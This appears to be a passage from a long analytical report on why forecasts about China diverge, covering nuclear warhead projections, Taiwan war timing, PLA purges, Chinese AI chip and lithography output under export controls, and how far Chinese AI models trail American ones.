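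Intentions are also weak evidence of capability. A leader can order the army to be ready for war by a certain date, but its equipment may still not work. The Pentagon reports that corrupt procurement left some Chinese missile silos with malfunctioning lids (recounted in Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

### Six years of warhead projections

The Pentagon sends Congress a report on China's military every year. Its figures for nuclear warheads have changed a great deal since 2020.

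| Report | Warheads at the time | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | at least double within a decade |
| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027, 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | over 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | over 600 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s | over 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 count was the first the Pentagon had published, and it was well below the 290 warheads that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, estimated for the same date. Most of the gap came from what each counted. FAS's *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* explains that the FAS figure included warheads for missiles and submarines not yet in service, and some old bombs for aircraft. Without those, FAS would have counted about 215.

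Then researchers studying commercial satellite images found the silo fields. *Pentagon Sees Faster Chinese Nuclear Expansion* (Bugos, 2021) reported that the Pentagon more than doubled its projection within a year. But nobody outside China knew how many silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. With 320 silos, China would need 160 warheads if it filled half of them with single-warhead missiles, and 960 if it filled all of them with missiles that carry three.

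By 2022 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 400 warheads, a level it had not expected China to reach until about the end of the decade. It projected that China would probably have about 1,500 by 2035 if it kept up its pace. *Pentagon: Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Exceeds 400 Warheads* (Bugos and Klare, 2023) describes this projection as an extrapolation from the earlier figures. The numbers support that description, since the projections of 700 warheads in 2027, 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 in 2035 rise by a constant 100 a year.

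The Pentagon had projected that China would have 1,500 nuclear warheads by 2035 if its build-up continued at the same pace, but it left that figure out of its 2024 report. An American defence official said that growth to 2035 should still be in line with earlier estimates, but that China might still be deciding what it wanted its forces to look like by then. *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports these remarks, but also describes 1,500 warheads as something that China "aims to obtain", which presents the Pentagon's projection as China's intention.

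In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China's production of nuclear warheads had slowed, but kept its projection that China would have 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to about 620 in January 2026. To reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add 95 a year, nearly five times as many as in 2025. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, it would have to add 76 a year.

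One slow year doesn't refute the Pentagon's projection. Extending its straight line back to 2026 gives about 600 warheads, close to the current estimate. China reached that number by adding warheads faster than the line and then slowing down, so production could speed up again. The projection of 700 warheads by 2027 will provide an early test.

### How much the outside experts accept

FAS's analysts now find it "increasingly plausible", in Korda's words, that China will have 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. They are less sure how many it has today. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can't reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 from the missiles, submarines and aircraft they can see. They reach 620 only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos with missiles.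 Korda's team has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, although the Pentagon may have information from spies or intercepted messages.

The public estimates therefore support each other less than they seem to. Kristensen and Korda produce both the FAS and SIPRI figures, and their total depends partly on the Pentagon's. Zhang's figure of 620 matches theirs. Kristensen and colleagues warn that estimates built on one another can create an echo chamber. If the new silos held no warheads and China had made none for them, China's total could be as low as 460 warheads.

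Whether China looks like a leading nuclear power or a distant third depends on what one counts. FAS's analysts firmly reject the claim that China is heading for parity with the United States. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile, which they put at about 3,700. Some American officials reply that the number of warheads isn't the right measure. Their argument has some merit, because China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia. But it keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 at most were deployed in January 2026.

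Plutonium supply could limit the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In 2023 an international panel of experts estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, along with 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Kristensen and colleagues think this is enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. To go far beyond that, China would have to produce more plutonium.

The most likely source is a pair of fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on China's southeast coast, which produce plutonium as they run. By some estimates they could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 100 warheads at the same rate. But the first reactor was still being tested in early 2025, other countries have had serious trouble with the technology, and China insists that the reactors are civilian. In 2021 James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, doubted that Beijing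 had decided to make more plutonium for weapons. Zhang, who has studied China's nuclear programme using Chinese-language sources, considers fissile material a weaker constraint than people often assume.

American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, projected more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon counted in 2020. That year the Pentagon projected that the stockpile would double in ten years, which was much too slow. By its own counts, the stockpile doubled in about two years and had roughly tripled by 2024.

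Zhang's history suggests a reason for that last miss. China's leaders settled the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016, years before anyone photographed the silos. A well-placed spy could therefore have reported the size of the buildup in 2020. But even a spy may be unable to find out the size of the 2035 arsenal, if the American official is right that Beijing hasn't decided.

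### What the warheads are for

Zhang argues that China sizes its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders see as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building warheads and producing material for them. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main enemy, and the old force could barely reach America.

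The need to be able to retaliate can justify a large increase in China's nuclear arsenal. Suppose China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States. An American first strike destroys 90 of them, and missile defences stop 8 of the remaining 10, so 2 get through. If China has 400 missiles and the strike again destroys 90% of them, 40 survive and the same defences let 32 through. These numbers are made up, but Chinese planners worry about this calculation. Better American defences raise the number of missiles China needs, even if its aims stay the same.

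Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Bugos cites, thinks this account is technically correct but too narrow. Zhao believes Beijing wants to force Washington to accept that each country can destroy the other, and to give up what Beijing sees as a campaign against it. In *Raising the minimum*, Goldstein (2022) sees a significant adjustment of China's traditional policy of keeping only a minimal deterrent. American military commanders have gone further and said China is abandoning that policy.

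The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, for accurate regional missiles. Such weapons make more sense for a limited nuclear war in Asia than for retaliating against American cities. This is evidence against the view that China wants only the ability to retaliate, but it is weak evidence, because the United States fielded its own low-yield warhead only a few years ago.

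The eventual size of the arsenal will be better evidence of China's aims. If China wants only to be able to retaliate, it can stop building once enough of its missiles would survive an attack, as it did in the 1980s, but if it wants parity it will have to build well past that point. An arsenal of 620 warheads, or even 1,000, is consistent with either aim.

China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Its government says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum level that national security requires but has never said what that level is, so this commitment is compatible with a wide range of arsenal sizes.

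### The 2027 date

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top American commander in the Pacific, warned that China could move against Taiwan within about six years. Fox News reports that Washington came to call this period the "Davidson window". The same year, the Pentagon wrote that China had set a new goal for modernising its forces by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027.

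The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report, excerpted in Small Wars Journal, that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later, American intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for taking the island. The two statements, which Reuters (2026) set side by side, look contradictory.

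The Pentagon's and the intelligence agencies' assessments are compatible, because the Pentagon described a readiness goal and the agencies described a decision. An order to be ready for war is not an order to attack, and armed forces routinely prepare for wars that their governments hope to avoid. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence: China Not on Taiwan Timeline*, writes that the new assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of what Burns said. Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary for a Taiwanese foundation, finds the agencies' conclusions unsurprising.

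The readiness goal still matters because expecting to lose is a strong reason not to attack, and a stronger PLA would weaken that reason. But the PLA may not meet the goal. Many independent analysts doubted in 2021 that it could defeat American forces by 2027, and the intelligence agencies report that Chinese officials think an invasion would be extremely difficult and could well fail.

None of these officials put a probability on war. Forecasters who want to do so have to judge how likely China's leaders are to choose war, and small differences in that judgment grow quickly over time. If one expert thinks the chance of an invasion is 2 percent in any given year and another thinks it is 10 percent, their estimates for 2027 differ by only 8 percentage points, but over ten years they imply chances of 18 percent and 65 percent.

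The chance also varies from year to year. Yang reports for CNN that, according to the intelligence agencies, Beijing's decision will depend on the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. An expert who expects the United States to stay out should give quite different odds from one who expects it to fight, even if they agree on everything about Beijing.

Experts may also be forecasting different events. The Pentagon lists an amphibious invasion, missile and air strikes, and possibly a naval blockade as ways China could try to force unification. A blockade is easier to carry out than a landing, and China could begin with a few ship inspections and call them off if the response was too strong. It is therefore reasonable to think a blockade is much more likely than an invasion. But a blockade would give the United States and Taiwan time to react, and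 Beijing might then have to choose between backing down and fighting a larger war. A forecast of "an attack on Taiwan" is hard to use unless it says which of these events it covers.

### Two ways to read the purges

Xi has removed dozens of senior officers from the PLA's air force, navy and Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles. Erickson notes in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's list of removals included some that nobody had reported publicly.

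The purges could mean that the PLA is in poor condition. American intelligence had concluded by early 2024 that corruption had eroded confidence in the PLA's abilities, especially in the Rocket Force. The Pentagon expects the investigations to disrupt operations in the short term because the PLA has lost experienced commanders. Kristensen and colleagues add that China's leaders may now be less willing to let the missile forces keep warheads on their missiles in peacetime.

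The same purges could leave Xi with a more dependable military. The Pentagon thought in 2024 that the corruption inquiry had probably led the Rocket Force to repair its missile silos, which would have made more of them usable. A leader who was serious about fighting would want to find such faults before a war. Officers who owe their promotion to Xi may also be quicker to carry out an order.

Both could be true, with the PLA weaker for a year or two and stronger afterwards. It is harder to say how the purges affect the risk of war. A leader who has just discovered that his generals were lying about their equipment has good reason to wait. But if the generals who remain are afraid to bring him bad news, he might start a war that a better-informed leader would avoid. The removals alone don't favour either conclusion. Better clues would be whether competent officers fill the vacant posts and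 whether large exercises go ahead on schedule.

### Planning for the worst

Military planners traditionally deal with this uncertainty by planning for what a rival could do and ignoring what it seems to want. One good reason is that ships and missile defences take a decade or more to build, while a friendly government can turn hostile in a week. Another is that being unprepared for a war is usually worse than preparing for one that never comes.

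Its main weakness is that the rival may follow the same rule. Each country then sees the other's precautions as a threat and adds more of its own, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

The United States is planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system for its territory that would be much larger than its current one. Americans can regard it as purely defensive, but according to Liang, US intelligence agencies think Chinese officials probably fear it will make the United States more willing to use force against China in a crisis. China can respond by adding missiles, which Americans can then cite as a reason for more weapons of their own.

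An October article in the US Naval Institute's journal already makes that argument, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site. The article imagines a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. It uses a Princeton simulation in which such a war uses up 65 to 76 percent of America's strategic warheads, and concludes that too few would be left to deter China from taking advantage. It recommends more warheads, more submarines and no arms treaty with Russia that leaves China out. Each step in this scenario is possible, but a planner who prepares for two nuclear wars in a row can always justify building more weapons.

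Hans Kristensen, who leads the Federation of American Scientists' work on nuclear arsenals, asked in an interview with The Cipher Brief whether the American response to China's buildup would solve the problem or create a worse one. Zhang argues that the extent of the buildup will depend heavily on which defences and first-strike weapons Washington builds. If that is right, a worst-case forecast can help bring about the larger Chinese arsenal by leading Washington to build weapons that China then responds to.

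The objection assumes that China mainly wants security, but if Beijing means to take Taiwan by force, American restraint could encourage it. Nobody can be sure which is true, so the safest preparations are those that work in either case. Anti-ship missiles in Taiwan make an invasion harder but don't threaten China's nuclear forces. Weapons that could destroy Chinese silos are a worse choice, because they give China a reason to expand its nuclear forces whether its government is frightened or aggressive.

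How much each source of disagreement matters depends on the year being estimated. For 2019, scope explains nearly all of the gap between the Pentagon's and FAS's estimates. For today's arsenal, poor data leave up to 160 warheads in doubt. By 2035, China would have about 800 warheads if it kept adding 20 a year and about 1,500 if it added 100. Which of these a forecast is closer to depends on which years' growth its model extends and on future choices in Beijing and Washington. The effects of models and choices are hard to separate, but choices probably matter more, since either government could change the pace. Future choices also explain most of the disagreement about Taiwan. Scope explains much of the rest, because a blockade and an invasion are different events, and conversion plays no part.

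## Why forecasts of Chinese technology and chipmaking diverge

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ranks China first in research on 69 of 74 important technologies. Yet China's most powerful AI chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as a chip the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Both can be true because "technological strength" can mean how much good research a country publishes, whether its firms can make the most advanced version of a product, or how widely its economy uses a technology. Forecasters often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

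### Papers, products and adoption

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker counts how many of the most-cited 10 percent of scientific papers on each technology from the past five years came from each country. Coughter of SSTI, an American group that promotes innovation, notes that the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007, and that China led in 57 of 64 from 2019 to 2023. The latest update, which covers 2021 to 2025, finds a high risk of Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies, meaning that China publishes over three times as much top research as the second-ranked country and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

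ASPI warns that its ranking measures research effort, not a country's current level of technology. The two can differ widely. Iran ranks ahead of the United States in smart materials and biofuels, while Japan makes the top five in only three technologies, although chip factories around the world depend on Japanese chemicals. Leading companies often keep their best work secret, and scientists tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which favours the largest research community. China also took the lead in papers on natural language processing during years when American companies were building the strongest language models.

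China's record on products is more mixed. Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, set goals for ten sectors. In 2024 Bloomberg's researchers judged that China led the world in 5 of 13 key technologies, including electric cars, solar panels and high-speed rail, and was catching up fast in seven more. The plan has done worst with the products that are hardest to make. China's C919 airliner still flies with Western engines, and China has no working version of the most advanced chipmaking machine, which was also one of the plan's goals.

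China's progress varies even within chipmaking equipment. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that carve and coat a chip. KLA specialises in inspection machines, so this is a modest benchmark. In lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern, China makes about five machines a year, while the Dutch market leader, ASML, makes 130.

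Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks a country's power depends most on how widely ordinary firms across its economy adopt general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which papers and flagship products don't measure. Adoption takes decades and depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant ones. In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain before the First World War largely because it was better at spreading new machinery through its industries. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but spread technology badly, and outsiders overrated it. Ding argues that China has the same weakness, so forecasts based on its best laboratories exaggerate its long-run growth.

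Electric cars, batteries and robots are the obvious counterexamples to Ding's argument. About half the new cars sold in China are electric, the country makes over three-quarters of the world's batteries, and its factories install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Robots are the best example, because factories have to reorganise work around them, while drivers can switch to electric cars with little adjustment. But most robots go to a few industries, mainly cars and electronics, and Ding's argument also covers small firms, hospitals and offices. China clearly spreads technology quickly through manufacturing, but this is weaker evidence about AI, which would do much of its work outside factories.

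### From wafers to finished AI chips

Huawei, the telecoms company that is also China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Each contains logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the logic dies by printing many at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. Outsiders can't count the finished chips, so they estimate them:

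good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Yield is the share that works. Stockpiled dies and memory are added to the new ones.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that if 70 percent of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 percent of its 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same formula gives about 18 percent at 665 square millimetres and 35 percent at 400. This is probably why Huawei went from two 665-square-millimetre dies in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 square millimetres in the newer Ascend 950.

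The table gives an invented example of a chip with two 400-square-millimetre dies and four memory stacks of eight layers each. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of working, only 43 percent of stacks work. Raising that chance to 95 percent increases the share of working stacks to 66 percent.

| Step | Cautious case | Hopeful case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 140 | 140 |
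| Dies that work | 25% | 40% |
| Enough dies for | 840,000 chips | 1.34 million chips |
| Memory stacks started | 7 million | 8 million |
| Stacks that work | 43% | 66% |
| Enough memory for | 750,000 chips | 1.3 million chips |
| Packages that work | 60% | 80% |
| Finished chips | 450,000 | 1.06 million |

Each of these improvements would be ordinary for a factory still refining its process, but together they more than double the total. Better die yield alone would not raise the total in the cautious case, because memory would run out first.

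Huawei is in much the same position. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Ascend chips in SemiAnalysis' baseline forecast would need at most 20,000 a month. Huawei can't have all the remaining capacity, because SMIC also makes phone chips and supplies rival AI chip designers. One of them, Cambricon, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and it also needs scarce memory.

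Production time adds more uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, takes three for similar chips. A wafer that SMIC starts in June would therefore count towards the next year's chip output.

### The ceiling of 200,000

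In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

Later evidence favours the higher figure. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025 for one model alone. Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2025 total at 800,000, but it takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis, so its estimate isn't fully independent of SemiAnalysis's.

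Foreign parts explain much of the gap. Huawei had got around American controls to stockpile over 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. At two dies per chip, that is enough for more than 1.4 million chips without any dies from SMIC. Chinese firms had also bought about 13 million foreign memory stacks in late 2024, just before the United States restricted them. Kessler spoke of production capacity, and if that meant what China could make without foreign parts, 200,000 may have been a fair estimate. But it was a very poor guide to how many chips Chinese AI developers would get.

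Dies are also easy to confuse with chips. Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some it already had, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, that is enough for only about 800,000 chips.

### Chinese chip output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, well above that earlier plan. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Epoch builds up its estimate from the memory available:

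- 750,000 chips with a slower, cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 with HBM smuggled in during 2026

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch infers them from sudden jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Epoch compares chips of different quality by converting them into Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million.

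| Huawei's 2026 output | As a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25% |
| Compute | under 4% |
| Compute, counting only chips with Chinese-made memory of any kind | about 2% |
| Compute, counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM | about 0.5% |

The third row covers the case where the slower memory is Chinese, which Epoch considers plausible. Epoch credits Huawei with about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, so with other Chinese designers included, the country would produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, still just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

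These percentages are for theoretical performance. Huawei probably does worse in practice, because its software is years behind Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But running a finished model often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data, and on that measure Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much per dollar as Nvidia's. Huawei also links up to 8,192 chips in a single system, compared with Nvidia's 72, although distant chips have to share congested connections.

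The supply of Chinese HBM is still in doubt. In late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping it without naming a supplier (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*). If that memory is foreign, even 0.5 percent is too high for purely Chinese output. Launching a chip earlier does little to raise total output while memory is short. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

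Epoch projects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Memory would be less of a problem for Huawei by then, with Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinking from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from under 3-fold to 9-fold. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still under a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

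SemiAnalysis sounds much more bullish and writes that Huawei and SMIC are on track to meet large domestic demand for logic dies. The two forecasts are compatible, because China could have plenty of dies for its own market but too little memory to use them all, or its chips could be far weaker than Nvidia's.

### Two surprises

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The number labels a generation of chips, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. American export controls from October 2022 had aimed to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres, and many people in Washington had treated that as the limit of what those factories could make.

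Chip engineers had less reason to be surprised. SMIC made the chip with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which shine light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres with these machines in 2018 by printing each layer several times. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Analysts had already found a simpler 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in 2022.

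After the phone came out, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there was no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. If Epoch's figures for 2026 are right, her assessment no longer holds, because SMIC is now supplying dies for about a million Ascend 950s a year.

The second surprise was a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls have kept them out of China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese government project had built a prototype, partly from second-hand ASML parts and with help from former ASML employees. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made any working chips.

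Before then, experts had mostly been pessimistic about China's progress. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Fang's *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (2025) reports that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found in July 2025 that Chinese lithography had made little progress in five years. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* likewise calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck. Forecasters on Metaculus were more optimistic. By August 2025, 27 of them had answered *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). Their median forecast was November 2027, with a one-in-four chance of success by mid-September 2025.

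The prototype shows that China was further along than CSET's finding suggested. It doesn't prove either group right, though, because it was built from salvaged parts and can generate light but is still far from making chips.

Sceptics have sometimes been clearly right. In 2022 crowd forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 3 percent chance that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography firm, would offer a more advanced machine, and it didn't. Chinese planners were too optimistic in their science plan for 2016 to 2020, which included 28-nanometre immersion machines, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

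### When China will have its own lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion chipmaking machines in 2026, according to Potkin's July Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. A little-known state firm in Shanghai planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that building a handful of machines is much easier than building ones that run reliably over thousands of wafers.

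The most careful public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026. It uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will make advanced chips in commercial volume, with two methods for EUV.

| Method | ASML's history | Starting point for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 23 years, from the first industry consortium in 1997 to commercial 5-nanometre chips in 2020 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 or 2044 |
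| Matching machines | 12 or 14 years from early demonstration machines to the same chips | 2025 prototype | 2037 or 2039 |

For immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, the same approach gives dates between 2032 and 2038.

The obvious weakness is that ASML is only one case, and China's situation differs in ways that could make the date earlier or later. Chinese engineers already know which approach worked. ASML, for instance, tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin. China can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and spend state money without waiting for a business case. The third phase of its main chip fund alone aims to invest $48 billion.

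On the other hand, ASML could rely on suppliers that were already the best in the world and on customers such as TSMC that helped it find faults. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's. Chinese firms also supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals for some older kinds of lithography, and have barely begun research on those for EUV. A single missing input can delay the whole machine, so the late 2030s seem a reasonable guess despite China's advantages.

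Other forecasts differ less than they seem to. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project replies that ASML's own EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 even if Chinese EUV machines don't produce chips in volume until 2040.

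Companies have their own reasons to announce early success. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex recently showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suspect that such announcements are meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. A better sign of progress would be SMIC using many Chinese machines for ordinary production.

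### Whether export controls delay China or speed it up

Some analysts think export controls will keep China behind for as long as the controls last. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* argued for controls on components such as light sources and optics, so that Chinese firms couldn't use imports to shorten the slow and expensive process of building their own chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI's figures support this view for the rest of the decade. Without EUV lithography, SMIC can't get past the 5-nanometre generation before 2030, while TSMC will keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area. Controls on memory also limit the number of chips China can make.

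Others think controls help China in the long run by giving its firms customers they could not have won otherwise. Chinese factories had little reason to risk their output on a local machine while they could buy a better one abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero, and analysts expect domestic chips to take 90 percent of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Every Chinese AI company that has to use Ascend chips helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software. Sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools have also surged since the controls began.

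Both views could be right at different times. Suppose China's chip output would start at 100 and grow 40 percent a year without controls, but start at 50 and grow 60 percent a year with them. Output would be lower under controls for the first five years and higher from the sixth. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why China's present chip shortage isn't enough to settle the argument about the 2030s.

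Chinese firms evidently still buy foreign chipmaking tools when they can, which suggests that export controls are a real cause of the switch to domestic ones. For example, Washington doesn't control hybrid bonders, which join layers of silicon and which Huawei needs for its plan to stack logic dies. Besi, the leading Dutch maker, got 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the last quarter. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so China is working on substitutes even where it faces no ban. Beijing was also paying for lithography research in 2002, long before the controls.

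Washington tends to control the tools that are hardest to copy, which limits what comparing tools can show. Slow progress in lithography could be due to the controls or to the difficulty of the machines.

The next two years should provide better evidence. Epoch expects China's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei's output then falls to what Chinese memory and smuggling can support, the case for delay gets stronger. If output keeps rising on Chinese parts and yields improve, substitution is working faster than Epoch expects. The AI Futures Project notes that the MATCH Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would block the immersion machines that China can still import. If it passes, a sudden rise in SMIC's use of Chinese machines would be evidence for substitution, while a stall in SMIC's expansion would be evidence for delay.

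The controls have clearly reduced the compute China can make this decade. It is much less certain whether they also bring forward the date when China no longer needs foreign machines. The AI Futures Project's range for immersion machines is consistent with either outcome.

For 2026, estimates of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's range from 0.5 to 25 percent, a fifty-fold difference. In proportional terms, about half of that difference arises because some estimates count chips and others measure computing power. The other half depends on whether chips with foreign or slower memory are included. Poor data matter less, since even the top of Epoch's range is only 6 percent of Nvidia's compute. They matter more for 2025, because nobody has published what the American ceiling of 200,000 chips included. In lithography, forecasts differ by about ten years because some predict a prototype and others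 a machine in commercial use. The choice of model can add as many as seven more years, judging by the AI Futures Project's own range for EUV. Future choices about controls and subsidies explain little of the disagreement before 2030 but could matter most after that.

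## How far Chinese AI models are behind

China makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, yet its best models trail America's by months, not years. The size of the gap depends on how people define it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it was slightly ahead of the best American models or about a year behind them, depending on the measure.

- Test scores: K3 got 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the strongest American model on general release, got 92.6.
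- Time: K3 matched American models that were about one and a half months old on one index of many tests, and five months old on another, as the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated.
- Cost for equal performance: the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which had a similar score.
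- Usefulness: K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). But it took nearly an hour per task and cost more than Opus 4.8.
- Unreleased capability: Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, since February. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models reach its level in March 2027.

Experts mostly argue about the frontier gap, which is the time between when a capability first appears in the leading country's models and when it appears in the follower's.

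### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability and every task has a difficulty:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Because CAISI estimates difficulty as well as ability, it can compare models that took different sets of tests.

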